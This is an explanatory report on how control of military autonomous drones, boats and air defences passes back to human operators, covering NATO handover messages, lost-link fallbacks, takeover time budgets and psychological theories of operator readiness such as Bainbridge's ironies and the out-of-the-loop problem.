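# Handing control of military autonomous systems back to human operators, and keeping those operators ready

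## What it means to hand control back to an operator

Many military drones, air defences, ground vehicles and boats now run largely on their own software while a person supervises them. Armed forces expect that person to take control when the software fails or reaches a decision reserved for a human. A *handover* is any transfer of control between an autonomous system and an operator, or between two operators or control stations. In a *takeover*, the operator takes control from the autonomous system, either because the system prompts them to or because they decide to.

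In July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled during a US Navy test off the coast of California. While officials worked on a software fault, a second autonomous boat ran into the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. A source cited in Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, blamed a combination of software failures and human error. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* says the second boat appeared to continue on its course in the footage.

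Reuters does not say how many people were controlling the boats. Suppose one operator had four of them. Boat 2 stops, so she opens its diagnostic page to read it. Meanwhile, boat 3 is heading for boat 2 at speed, and its status display looks normal. To prevent the collision, she has to look away from the fault she knows about, see that boat 3 will not turn, choose a command that will stop it, and send that command early enough for the boat to slow down.

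The Pentagon is working towards fleets run by about this many people, or fewer. In January 2026 it offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's spoken or typed intent into instructions for many vehicles at once, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the programme is meant to let a single operator direct a mixed fleet across several domains. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs one of the sponsoring offices, said at the launch that the human must always keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why", which the operator with four boats did not have for boat 3.

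### Autonomy, one function at a time

The word "autonomous" describes a function better than a whole vehicle. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, took this view in 2012. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) quotes the board's definition of autonomy as a capability that makes "a particular action of a system" automatic or, within specified boundaries, self-governing. For instance, a boat may navigate by itself while a person chooses the target and decides whether to fire.

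The uncrewed fighters that the US Air Force is buying to accompany crewed ones have this split within a single aircraft. Flight autonomy software handles the basics of flying. Separate mission autonomy software, from other companies, turns an operator's basic directions into manoeuvres, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains. So it matters which function the operator takes over. A pilot who redirects such an aircraft takes control of the mission but leaves the flying to the flight autonomy software, so redirecting it doesn't help if that software has failed.

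Official definitions of autonomy do not establish whether anyone is ready to intervene. US policy calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that a weapon with an override still counts as autonomous under this definition, whereas NATO defines autonomy as functioning "without outside intervention".

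### Supervising, and knowing what is going on

In *supervisory control*, an operator sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes when needed. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided this work into five roles, whose usual order is planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the outcome (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010, *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*). A takeover is an intervention, and how often an operator has to intervene depends on how good the planning and instructions were.

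With the operator *in the loop*, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. With the operator *on the loop*, it acts unless a person stops it. These arrangements are adjacent levels on a well-known ten-level scale of automation, which Chen and colleagues reproduce. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, it gives the operator a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. If the operator is distracted, a level 5 system waits to fire, while a level 6 system fires once the time to veto runs out.

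In both arrangements the operator needs *situation awareness*, which psychologists divide into three levels. The Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a study of how airmen and autonomous systems should work together, describes them as data, understanding of the data in light of operational goals, and projection of future events. For the operator of an air-defence battery they might look like this:

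1. *Noticing what is happening.* A new track has appeared on the screen, fast and descending.
2. *Understanding what it means.* The track follows the route that friendly aircraft use to come home, but the battery has classified it as a missile.
3. *Anticipating what comes next.* The battery is in automatic mode and will fire within seconds.

An operator can have the first level without the others. She may read every number on the display correctly and still not realise that the battery is about to shoot down a friendly aircraft. The situation she has to understand also includes the machine itself. The Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist reports that even highly trained pilots do not fully understand all the modes of their automated flight systems.

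### Why an operator has to take over

In a *declared failure*, the system detects that it cannot continue and raises an alarm. Boat 2 might send a fault message, or a drone might report that it has lost satellite navigation. The operator then knows that something is wrong and roughly where to look, though she may not know what to do about it.

Sometimes a working system hands back control because it has reached a *reserved decision*, one that its owners want a person to make. Ukraine's Avengers software identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, while people validate the targets and allocate the munitions, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. At 12,000 a week, that averages one every 50 seconds, day and night. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted staff handling that volume may approve recommendations they cannot meaningfully re-examine. People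 can also make the decision in advance. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that chose its target with the help of a map that people had drawn. The people who drew the map also exercised human authority, but they did so before the drone had picked a target.

The remaining case is the *silent failure*, in which the system goes wrong and raises no alarm. A likely but unproven example is the crash of a YFQ-42A, one of the Air Force's new uncrewed fighters, shortly after takeoff on 6 April 2026. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the loss to an autopilot miscalculation for the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The manufacturer's statement mentions no warning to the operator, and there may well have been none, because an autopilot with the wrong weight also checks the flight against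 that weight.

A system can even fail silently while every component works. The naval guns Phalanx and Goalkeeper, which defend ships against incoming missiles at close range, engage any target whose speed, angle of approach and similar features fall within preset limits. Schraagen notes that they will also destroy a friendly target that fits those limits. The gun reports no fault in such a case because it is operating as designed.

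Silent failures are the hardest of these cases for an operator. An alarm can warn her of a fault only if somebody foresaw it and wrote a check for it. The Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist calls most automation to date brittle, meaning that it works well in the situations its designers envisaged and needs a human for all the others. Nobody wrote checks for those other situations, so the operator has to find the fault herself, often on a display that draws on the same faulty data. Her time to act is already running out before she knows that something is wrong.

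The operator also has to be right when she doubts the machine, and if the machine is good, she usually won't be. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system errs in one engagement out of 1,000, and that an excellent supervisor becomes suspicious in 90% of the cases where it errs and 2% of the cases where it is correct. Over 1,000 engagements she will have about 0.9 justified suspicions and about 20 unjustified ones, so only around 4% of her suspicions will be sound. If she acts on all of them, she will mostly be stopping an air defence system that was about to hit a real missile, but if she learns to ignore them, she will miss the real error too. This problem arises wherever errors are rare, and it gets worse as the machine improves.

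Engineers can turn some silent failures into declared ones by having the software report its confidence, as The Cipher Brief recommends for targeting systems. This helps to the extent that confidence drops when the software is wrong, and in the weight miscalculation it might not have dropped.

### Which systems raise the problem in 2026

Armed forces seldom publish how long their operators have to take over. Except for the interceptor figure, the times here are estimates based on speed and distance.

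Air defences give operators the least time to take control. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone destroys incoming drones without a person's approval for each one, and according to The Cipher Brief, such supervised systems fire in fractions of a second. An operator can't take over in that time, but can set the rules beforehand and stop the next engagement. Longer-range batteries allow more time. A missile flying just below the speed of sound takes about a minute to cover 20 kilometres, though detection and identification use up part of that minute.

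Drones that home in by themselves when an enemy jams their radio link are an unusual case. The operator can't take over once the link is lost, even if the drone flies on for several minutes, so any takeover has to happen before the jamming starts.

The supervisor of uncrewed wingmen is also busy flying a fighter. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time in early October 2026. The Air Force wants at least 500 such aircraft by 2032. It is still unclear how many each pilot will manage. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) describes past proposals ranging from three to eight per crewed fighter. It also quotes Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, who said of operators in general that the cognitive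 load is already "literally overwhelming" their ability to do everything asked of them. A pilot might have a few seconds for a wingman in trouble during a dogfight or near the ground, but would have more time in level transit.

Unlike aircraft, boats and ground vehicles can stop, which often gives the operator minutes to respond. Stopping did not help the stalled boat off California, since a boat doing 35 knots covers 500 metres in under half a minute. On land, Ukraine has held front-line positions for 45 days with armed robots, though operators drove them remotely. The US Army planned to evaluate commercial autonomy on its own vehicles in May 2026, according to its *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*. DefenseScoop reported plans for a joint demonstration of robotic vehicles in North Dakota that October.

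Large drones at cruising height usually give the crew the most time to respond. They can circle while the crew works out what is wrong, so the crew may have many minutes, but it has only seconds during takeoff and landing.

### What a successful takeover requires

For the transfer itself to work, the link must carry the command, the controls must respond, and everyone must agree on who is in charge of which function. The operator must then understand the situation well enough to choose the right action, and still have the skill to carry it out. She may have lost that skill if the machine has done the job for months; Chen and colleagues list the loss of manual skills among the risks of automation. All of this must fit within the *time budget*, the time between the warning of a failure and the moment when a correct action would come too late.

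Each condition can fail while the others hold. A few weeks before the California collision, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The Maritime Executive attributes this to an inadvertent command from a human participant, so the fault was in the command itself and not in its transmission.

Because a takeover needs all three, its chance of success is a product:

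$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{transfer}) \times P(\text{understanding} \mid \text{transfer}) \times P(\text{skill} \mid \text{transfer, understanding})$$

If each of the three factors is 0.9, the takeover succeeds about 73% of the time. The factors are conditional because they are correlated in practice. For example, an operator who rarely practises will probably be worse at both reading the situation and handling the vehicle.

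No single kind of study measures the whole product. Design analysis uses manuals, interfaces and link delays. It can show that a takeover is impossible, for example because the signal arrives after the deadline, but not whether a person will manage one that is possible. Theory explains why people who have only been watching tend to respond late and badly (the *out-of-the-loop problem*), but it predicts the direction of this effect better than its size.

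In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, people could direct up to 16 missiles in flight before their performance declined. Other studies found lower limits for drones, and the number that one person could supervise tended to fall as the vehicles needed more manual control. The limit of 16 therefore applies to the missile task and its level of automation, and it would be a mistake to use it to staff a drone squadron.

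Field trials add real vehicles, weather and fatigue. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied commanders who each supervised a swarm at military training sites. The commanders picked "plays" for groups of vehicles rather than driving individual ones, as Oregon State University explained. Their estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold for a few minutes at a time, but they still completed their missions, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. This is good evidence that trained people can direct a swarm, but much weaker evidence on whether they would have caught a silent failure while overloaded.

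Accident investigators reconstruct failed takeovers in which lives were at stake, often second by second. They rarely examine takeovers that went smoothly, so their reports cannot give a success rate. In skill-retention studies, researchers train people and test them again weeks or months later. This measures the loss of skill more directly than any other method, but the participants know that a test is coming, unlike an operator whose boat is about to hit another.

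## How a handover works, from trigger to takeover

A takeover usually begins with a fault and, if all goes well, ends with the machine back in operation. In between, control has to pass from the software to a person and stay with that person long enough to be useful. Interface standards and design analyses describe the messages, switches and delays involved. They are good evidence of where a handover can fail, but they contain no measurements of real operators.

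*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) lists three ways of controlling an autonomous weapon: restricting what it may attack, restricting where it may operate, and supervising it while it runs. Supervision has to work when the plan behind the restrictions turns out to be wrong. A remote operator supervises entirely through an interface, so its design limits what she can take over and how fast.

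### From fault to recovery, step by step

Suppose a twin-engined drone is flying on autopilot while an operator watches from the ground, and engine 2 starts to lose power.

1. *Detecting the fault.* Monitoring software compares the engine's readings with the values it expects and flags a fault when the gap passes a threshold. A tight threshold catches the fault early but also reacts to harmless fluctuations.
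2. *Alerting the operator.* A light flashes on her display. In an example from STANAG 4586, NATO's standard for drone control stations, the operator clicks on the light, the station requests details from the aircraft's software, and a window with the engine data opens. From the light alone she learns only that engine 2 has a problem.
3. *Offering control.* An alert describes a condition, whereas an offer hands someone a job. A useful offer names the function, the deadline and the consequence of silence. For instance, the drone will turn for home in 40 seconds unless she takes over its altitude.
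4. *Accepting control.* She presses a button reserved for this purpose. If silencing the alarm counted as acceptance, the autopilot could let go when she only wanted some quiet.
5. *Matching the control settings.* The autopilot is running the healthy engine at 80% power, but the throttle lever on her console is at idle. If control passes now, the healthy engine drops to idle too. The console can refuse the transfer until the lever matches, or it can start from the autopilot's setting and respond only to her later movements. Engineers call the result a *bumpless transfer*.
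6. *Confirming who has control.* Her display should show the mode that the aircraft reports, because the command she sent may not have arrived. Two pilots in a cockpit do this aloud: one says "you have control" and the other answers "I have control".
7. *Restoring stable operation.* She secures a safe height and speed before she looks for the cause of the fault.
8. *Returning control to the machine.* Once someone has fixed or contained the fault, she gives the altitude back to the autopilot and checks that it is holding it.

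Mismatched settings can be dangerous. In 2006, a lever in the wrong position cut off the fuel to a Predator B over Arizona.

Returning control to the autopilot can also go wrong. Suppose the operator turned the drone away from a ridge during the emergency. If the autopilot still has the old route in memory, it will turn back towards the ridge as soon as she engages it. It would be worse if the autopilot engaged itself when the engine readings recovered, while she was mid-turn.

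In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) sorted 361 requirements from 14 standards, technical reports and papers into categories. They then tried the categories on 448 more requirements and could place 412 of them. One example requires a robot to enter a safe mode when it fails, and another requires a human to authorise the restart. Together, these rules stop the robot from resuming work merely because its fault has cleared.

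### Passing an aircraft between control stations

NATO wrote STANAG 4586 so that one country's control station could operate another country's drone. The station sends standard messages, and software called the vehicle-specific module translates them for the particular aircraft. A draft of the third edition contains the full set of messages, but the later edition now in force (NATO, 2017) may differ in detail.

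The draft defines a handover as passing an aircraft or its payload from one station to another, or transferring control of the data link. This is too narrow for a discussion of autonomy because it leaves out taking over from the autopilot, which requires a different message that changes the flight mode. A station can therefore receive an aircraft while the autopilot keeps flying it.

There are five levels of interoperability, which determine how much a station can do with someone else's drone:

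| Level | What the station can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's sensor data indirectly, through another system |
| 2 | Receive the sensor data directly from the drone |
| 3 | Monitor or control the payload, such as a camera |
| 4 | Monitor or control the aircraft, except for launch and recovery |
| 5 | Control the aircraft, including launch and recovery |

Level 4 covers flying the drone but not operating its payload, which is level 3. A crew that flies the drone and points its camera is using both levels, and two crews in different places can split these jobs.

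Now suppose station A is flying a drone at level 4 and station B has to take over. The exchange goes roughly like this:

1. B sends an authorisation request that identifies the aircraft, the level, and whether B wants to monitor or control.
2. The vehicle-specific module finds that A already controls the aircraft, and refuses.
3. A sends the same type of message, marked "relinquish".
4. B repeats its request. The module grants it and replies with the access that B now has.

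B can also mark its request as an override. The module then transfers the aircraft without A's consent, unless A is also asserting an override. This lets a working station take over an aircraft from one that has stopped responding properly. But if A's crew had left their station asserting an override and then become incapacitated, B could not take control while A's connection held.

Control of a payload is less secure. A crew operating the camera loses it whenever the station flying the aircraft specifically requests it.

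These rules prevent two stations from holding the same function at once, but no station controls the aircraft between A's release and B's successful request. A gap of a second or two will not harm a drone cruising on autopilot. However, the release message has no field that names the next station, so the crews have to arrange which station takes over by other means. If each crew thinks the other has control, the gap could last much longer.

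The opposite confusion can follow an override, when A's crew keep sending commands to an aircraft they no longer control. NATO's draft allows but does not require stations to listen to every grant on the network, which A's display could use to show that B has taken over. In 2017 the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain lost track of which console controlled the steering, even though all the consoles were on one ship.

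The messages also take time. NATO's draft standard allows up to two seconds between an operator's input and an authorisation request leaving the station. It allows one second for a change of flight mode, and half a second for the command that terminates the flight. An operator who has to gain control of a drone and then switch off its autopilot could lose three seconds inside a station that complies with the standard. The radio link and her own thinking add further delay. At an approach speed of 40 metres per second, the drone covers 120 metres in those three seconds.

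Some takeovers are impossible over a slow link. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) warn in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, an introduction to a NATO group's work on uncrewed vehicles, that delays can rule out manual control of a vehicle's fastest movements. Suppose a gust rolls a small drone in half a second, but the picture sent to the operator and her reply together take a full second. Her correction arrives after the roll has changed, and it may make matters worse. She can still send a new heading or height if the autopilot works.

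NATO's STANAG 4586 explicitly leaves out operators' proficiency and the concepts of operation that would govern a transfer, so it does not cover whether the person receiving the aircraft is ready to take over. Two stations can transfer control of a drone without a technical fault even if the new operator does not know why it is circling there.

The standard also covers only aircraft. According to *Interoperability of Armed Forces Unmanned Systems*, a paper on the INTERACT standardisation project, NATO has promulgated no standard for controlling uncrewed systems across all domains. The project is working on proposals that include a controlled handover between stations. Until such a standard is in force, a navy and an army that want to pass a boat or a ground robot between them have to agree on their own procedure.

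### When nobody can take over

Draper and colleagues point out that once the data link is gone, an operator can neither recognise an unexpected situation nor react to it. The drone keeps moving, so it needs a *fallback state*, which is whatever the system does by itself if nobody takes over. If no fallback is programmed, the drone by default carries on with its last instructions until it hits something or runs out of fuel.

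Under NATO's draft, the operator chooses the recovery actions while planning the mission. The choices differ in how much priority they give to safety over finishing the job. The format for mission plans has places for an emergency route, a holding pattern and a communications time-out in seconds. A lost-link plan for a surveillance drone might look like this, with times invented for illustration:

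- For the first 10 seconds, continue as planned in case the link comes back.
- After 10 seconds, try the backup link and climb to improve reception.
- After 60 seconds, fly to a safe holding point and circle.
- When the fuel falls to the reserve needed for the trip, follow the emergency route home and land.

At 50 metres per second, this drone travels 500 metres before it responds to losing the link, and 3 kilometres before it turns for the holding point. Shorter timers would reduce those distances but would also make the drone abort missions over brief dropouts, which an enemy could cause by jamming the link for a few seconds at a time.

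The best fallback depends on the vehicle and even on the function. A drone at height can circle, while a boat can stop. An air-defence battery can cease fire, which protects friendly aircraft but lets an incoming missile through. Draper and colleagues describe a way to treat the functions of one aircraft differently. When its link is degraded, the aircraft should still be able to continue its mission within its rules of engagement, one of which is that it may use force only if a human operator has authorised it. The drone can therefore keep flying and navigating by itself, but it cannot open fire without that authorisation.

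Fallbacks complicate handovers between stations. In NATO's draft, lost-link strategy is specific to each type of vehicle, so an operator's two types of drone may respond differently to the same jamming. A crew that receives a drone in flight also inherits the lost-link plan the previous crew loaded. If the emergency route leads to a runway that has since closed, the new crew needs to find that out while the link still works.

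Delayed messages can also cause errors when the link returns. NATO recommends a time stamp on every message but does not require one, and a receiver treats messages without time stamps as if they had been sent in the order they arrived. It could therefore treat an old command to descend, delayed in the network, as a new one. Before sending anything else, the operator should check which mode the aircraft reports.

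### Who starts the transfer

An operator, the machine or a fixed rule can trigger a handover. Most systems need all three because each misses cases that another would catch.

After a silent failure, only the operator can start a transfer, and she may notice the failure late or not at all. She can also start one by accident, for example by bumping the control stick and disengaging the autopilot. If the display doesn't show the change prominently, she may still believe the autopilot is flying.

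A machine can monitor thousands of values continuously, but it can start a transfer only for problems that its checks cover. Its designers have to trade off late alerts against false alarms. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) suggest notifying the operator when the system nears the limits of the conditions its designers planned for, before it fails. They acknowledge that these limits could be hard to detect. For example, a camera-based system in thickening fog may have no reliable measure of how much it is missing.

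An alert can also arrive on time and still be useless. The failures that Larwood and colleagues list include output that changes too often and output that an operator cannot understand quickly enough. In their analysis, an operator who receives several incomprehensible messages may start to ignore the system, or may follow its recommendations without understanding the reasons for them. They analyzed a fictional air traffic control tool, so their work identifies possible failures but doesn't show how common they are.

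A fixed rule might transfer control at a boundary on the map, below a certain height or at a set time. Everyone can see the handover coming and prepare, but the rule takes no account of whether the operator is free, and it can become unstable near its threshold. For example, a rule might give the operator control when a boat's position error exceeds 10 metres and return control to the boat when the error falls below 10 metres. If the error wanders between 9 and 11 metres, control will switch back and forth. Larwood and colleagues mention *hysteresis*, which means using different thresholds in the two directions, as a remedy for this sort of instability. The boat could hand over control when the error exceeds 10 metres and resume control only when it falls below 5.

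With any of these triggers, a handover can leave nobody in control if the machine releases a function before a person has accepted it. Designers can largely prevent this by making the machine keep the function until someone accepts it, and switch to its fallback state if it cannot keep it. An operator's override should take effect without waiting for the software to accept it, because otherwise a faulty program could keep control by never responding.

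### All at once or in stages

A transfer can be abrupt, with the operator taking over everything at once, or gradual, with the operator getting time to prepare or taking over one function at a time.

*Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) compares planned and forced handovers using cars and warships. A self-driving car nearing the end of the area where it can drive itself can plan the handover. The driver has time to get back into the task, and if she isn't ready, the car can pull over. On a warship, battle damage may force a handover at short notice, in a situation too complex for the automation. The operator may not have been following the task at all, may be out of practice, and may have another main job on board.

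Frizell and Weir conclude that warship designers should avoid relying on a standby operator where possible. They would either automate a task only partly, with a person still in control, or automate it so completely that nobody has to step in, even when the automation fails. They support this demanding position with reasoning and the comparison with cars, not with takeover times from ships. Still, their contrast suggests that the planned handover is workable because it has an early warning and a safe alternative if the person is not ready. A designer can sometimes supply both on a ship or a drone.

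Adding more automation does not necessarily give the operator more time or understanding. Frizell and Weir also consider a backup system that tries to recover from the failure before any human steps in. If the backup fails too, its attempts have used up some of the operator's time, and she takes over with more damage and less understanding than if she had stepped in at the start. By contrast, a fallback state such as stopping or circling can give her more time, provided that the vehicle is safe where it stops or circles.

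A gradual transfer has its own risks, especially if the software blends its commands with the operator's. Suppose a boat is heading for a rock. The autopilot steers 20 degrees to the left and the operator steers 20 degrees to the right. Either turn would clear the rock, but if the software gives them equal weight, the boat goes straight ahead and hits it. It is safer to divide the work by function, so that the autopilot keeps the boat steady and the operator alone chooses the direction. In a chapter of Williams and Scharre's NATO collection *Autonomous Systems*, Theunissen and Suarez favour combining human and autonomous control for many tasks. Some experimental systems also shift functions according to the operator's workload, which is called adaptive automation.

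Staged transfers also take longer, but there may be time for one if the machine detects the limit in advance. Otherwise, it is often best for the machine to enter the fallback state first and hand over afterwards, so that the operator takes control of a drone that is circling rather than diving.

### Fitting the takeover into the time available

Whatever the design, a takeover succeeds only if all its steps fit into the time before the harm occurs:

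$$t_{\text{alert}} + t_{\text{access}} + t_{\text{orientation}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{action and response}} \leq T_{\text{available}}$$

Here $t_{\text{alert}}$ is the time from the failure to the alert, and $t_{\text{access}}$ is the time the operator needs to reach the right display and controls. During $t_{\text{orientation}}$ she works out what is going on, and during $t_{\text{decision}}$ she chooses what to do. The last term covers her action and the vehicle's response, because a boat takes time to stop after she presses the button. $T_{\text{available}}$ is the time from the failure to the harm.

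Suppose a drone boat travelling at 30 knots (15.4 metres per second) loses obstacle detection 600 metres from a hazard. It will reach the hazard in 39 seconds. Assume the alert takes 2 seconds, access 5, orientation 15, the decision 5, and the action and the boat's response 10. The total is 37 seconds, so the operator avoids the hazard with 2 seconds left.

Of the 39 seconds, the alert takes the first 2 and the action and response need the last 10. That leaves her a time budget of 27 seconds for thinking, of which she needs 25.

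Takeover times also vary in practice. Suppose orientation times are normally distributed with a mean of 15 seconds and a standard deviation of 5 seconds, while the other steps take a fixed time. About a third of takeovers would come too late, even though the average one is on time. For 95% to succeed, the boat would have to lose its detection about 700 metres from the hazard instead of 600. A designer who checks the formula using only average times could therefore approve a system that often fails.

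Now suppose the operator is busy with another boat for 10 seconds after the alert. The total rises to 47 seconds and the takeover comes 8 seconds late. She makes no mistakes, but the boat hits the hazard 2 seconds after she starts to act. If she has three other boats and each occupies her for a tenth of the time, she will already be busy when about 30% of such failures occur.

Three changes could save the boat:

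| Case | Time available | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator free | 39 s | 37 s | 2 s to spare |
| Operator busy for 10 s | 39 s | 47 s | 8 s late |
| Busy, but the alert comes 10 s earlier | 49 s | 47 s | 2 s to spare |
| Busy, but the boat is doing 20 knots | 58 s | 47 s | 11 s to spare |
| Boat stops itself | 39 s | 12 s | 27 s to spare |

To alert the operator earlier, the system has to detect the problem sooner, for instance from a decline in the sensor's performance. Speeding up the alarm after the sensor has failed could save at most 2 seconds, and the busy operator needs 8 more.

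Lowering the boat's speed helps even if diagnosis doesn't improve. With these times, the busy operator succeeds at any speed below about 24.8 knots. A commander could therefore set a speed limit based on how far ahead the boat's sensors reach and how many boats each operator has. However, going slower may be a serious disadvantage under fire.

An automatic stop doesn't require the boat to wait for the operator. The boat needs 2 seconds to detect the failure and 10 more to stop, on the cautious assumption that stopping takes as long as the whole action step. It could also wait for her first and stop only if no command has come after 29 seconds, the last moment that leaves 10 seconds for stopping. An operator who is free sends her command after 27 seconds and keeps the boat moving, but a busy one would take 37, so the boat would stop by itself. If the designer sets the timer more than 2 seconds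 earlier for safety, the boat will begin stopping before even the free operator sends her command.

The boat has also just lost the sensor that would measure its distance to the hazard, so its software can't calculate the time to a collision with something it hasn't detected. It can instead use the distance over which the water was clear at the last good scan. If that was 600 metres, the boat has at least 39 seconds before it can hit anything stationary.

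If another vessel is approaching head-on at 30 knots, though, the time available falls to about 19 seconds, and even an operator who is free will be about 18 seconds late. Stopping at once takes only 12 seconds, but it leaves the boat in the other vessel's path, like the stalled boat off California. A boat that stops automatically therefore also has to alert nearby boats early enough for them to turn away.

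## Why theory expects a standby operator to be unready

The calculation for the drone boat allowed its operator 15 seconds to work out what was going on. Psychologists have several theories about why someone who has only been watching may need much longer than that, or may reach the wrong answer. The theories grew out of research on power stations, chemical plants, radar rooms and cockpits. They overlap a good deal but differ on causes, which matters in practice because relieving boredom won't help an operator whose display hides the fault.

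### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make the operator's part in it harder. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. *Designers automate whatever they know how to automate.* The operator keeps the tasks they could not work out, so her job is a collection of leftovers that nobody planned as a job.
2. *The leftovers are watching and taking over.* She usually takes over when something has gone wrong, which is when she needs more skill than average and less to do.
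3. *Manual skill fades without use.* The fine judgement of how far to move a control, and when, is especially vulnerable. A rusty operator overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and then can't tell whether the fault or her own handling is causing the trouble.
4. *Knowledge fades too.* People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens.
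5. *She has no current picture of the process.* Someone running a plant by hand remembers recent decisions and predictions as well as readings. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may come in a quarter to half an hour before their turn to build up this picture.

Automation therefore leaves the operator with a task that only somebody already in control could do well. Simulator practice can restore her handling skills and general knowledge, but it can't give her knowledge of the current situation. An operator who rehearsed engine failures last week still doesn't know which way her drone was turning when today's alarm went off.

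Monitoring is no easier, because engineers install a computer to do the job better than a person and then ask a person to check it. An air-defence computer might combine four sensors and classify a track in a tenth of a second. The operator can't repeat that calculation in time, so she can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this task impossible if human judgement was too poor for the original job. This is slightly overstated, because the operator may know something the computer doesn't, such as that a friendly patrol is coming home early.

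Automatic control can also hide a failure by correcting for it. If ice builds up on a drone's left wing, the autopilot keeps the wings level by applying more and more right aileron, so the flight path on the operator's display stays straight. When the ailerons reach their limit and the autopilot disconnects, the operator takes over an aircraft that is already rolling. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for such unusual control movements and to fail obviously.

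She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. The aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett made a similar point about aircraft to the US government's Volpe Center, saying that supervising an autopilot is different for someone who is used to flying by hand. A drone squadron whose first supervisors are former pilots may therefore do better at first than it does ten years later with the same software.

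Bainbridge accepted a human fallback where the process can safely keep running for several minutes, because a person then has time to find the problem and shut the process down. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would automate it. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, she concludes that they should not build the process. F-16 fighters have such a response for an imminent crash into the ground. The Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist explains that the software takes control at the last possible instant, flies the escape manoeuvre and returns the aircraft to the pilot with its wings level.

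### The out-of-the-loop problem

Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became the US Air Force's chief scientist, developed a theory of how supervisors lose track of what is happening. A 2015 study from her Air Force office lists three causes.

There are three theoretical reasons to expect a standby operator to be unready. The first is weak feedback. A pilot in a cockpit can feel an engine running roughly, but a remote operator learns of it only if somebody designed a display for it. The second is poor monitoring, because people are bad at watching for long periods. The third is *passive processing*. An operator who reads that a boat turned left takes in less than one who decided to turn it left, even if both see the same screen.

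After a 1995 experiment on an automated navigation task, Endsley and Esin Kiris concluded that participants most likely lost situation awareness because they were processing information passively. If so, a better display won't be enough. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, takes this view. Its design standard requires designers to give users meaningful tasks at every level of automation because awareness "cannot be sustained passively".

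An operator who is out of the loop takes longer to notice a problem and then longer to understand it. A good alarm can remove most of the delay in noticing, but it does much less to speed up understanding, which was already the longest step in the boat example.

Endsley, in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, draws a conclusion that she calls the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to have the information they need and to take over successfully. This is a claim about what happens once the automation has failed. The overall risk also depends on how often it fails:

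$$P(\text{harm}) = p \times (1 - s)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the automation fails on a mission, and $s$ is the chance that the operator then takes over successfully. Suppose an old system fails on 1 mission in 100 and its operators rescue 90% of those missions, so harm follows on 1 mission in 1,000. An upgraded system fails on 1 mission in 1,000, but its operators are so far out of the loop that they rescue half of those missions, so harm follows on 1 mission in 2,000.

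With these invented numbers, the upgrade halves the risk even though it makes the operators much worse at taking over. But a planner who assumed that they would still rescue 90% would have expected harm on 1 mission in 10,000, a fifth of the actual risk. The conundrum therefore undermines any safety calculation that treats the operator's success rate as fixed, but it gives no reason to keep automation unreliable.

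### Why attention fades on watch

The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in detecting rare signals as a watch goes on. Psychologists began studying it in the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated why British airborne radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. Bainbridge cites Mackworth for the claim that nobody can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist says only that performance can begin to decline after as little as 30 minutes. This weaker claim is safer, because a watchkeeper whose detection rate falls from, for example, 85% to 75% still finds most of the contacts.

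Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, argue that the decline occurs because watching uses up mental resources faster than the watcher can replace them. The main rival explanation is that the task bores people, giving them so little to do that their minds wander. Peter Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, also blames a loss of agency. He argues that designers and experimenters largely create the decline by making people attend to dull displays they did not choose.

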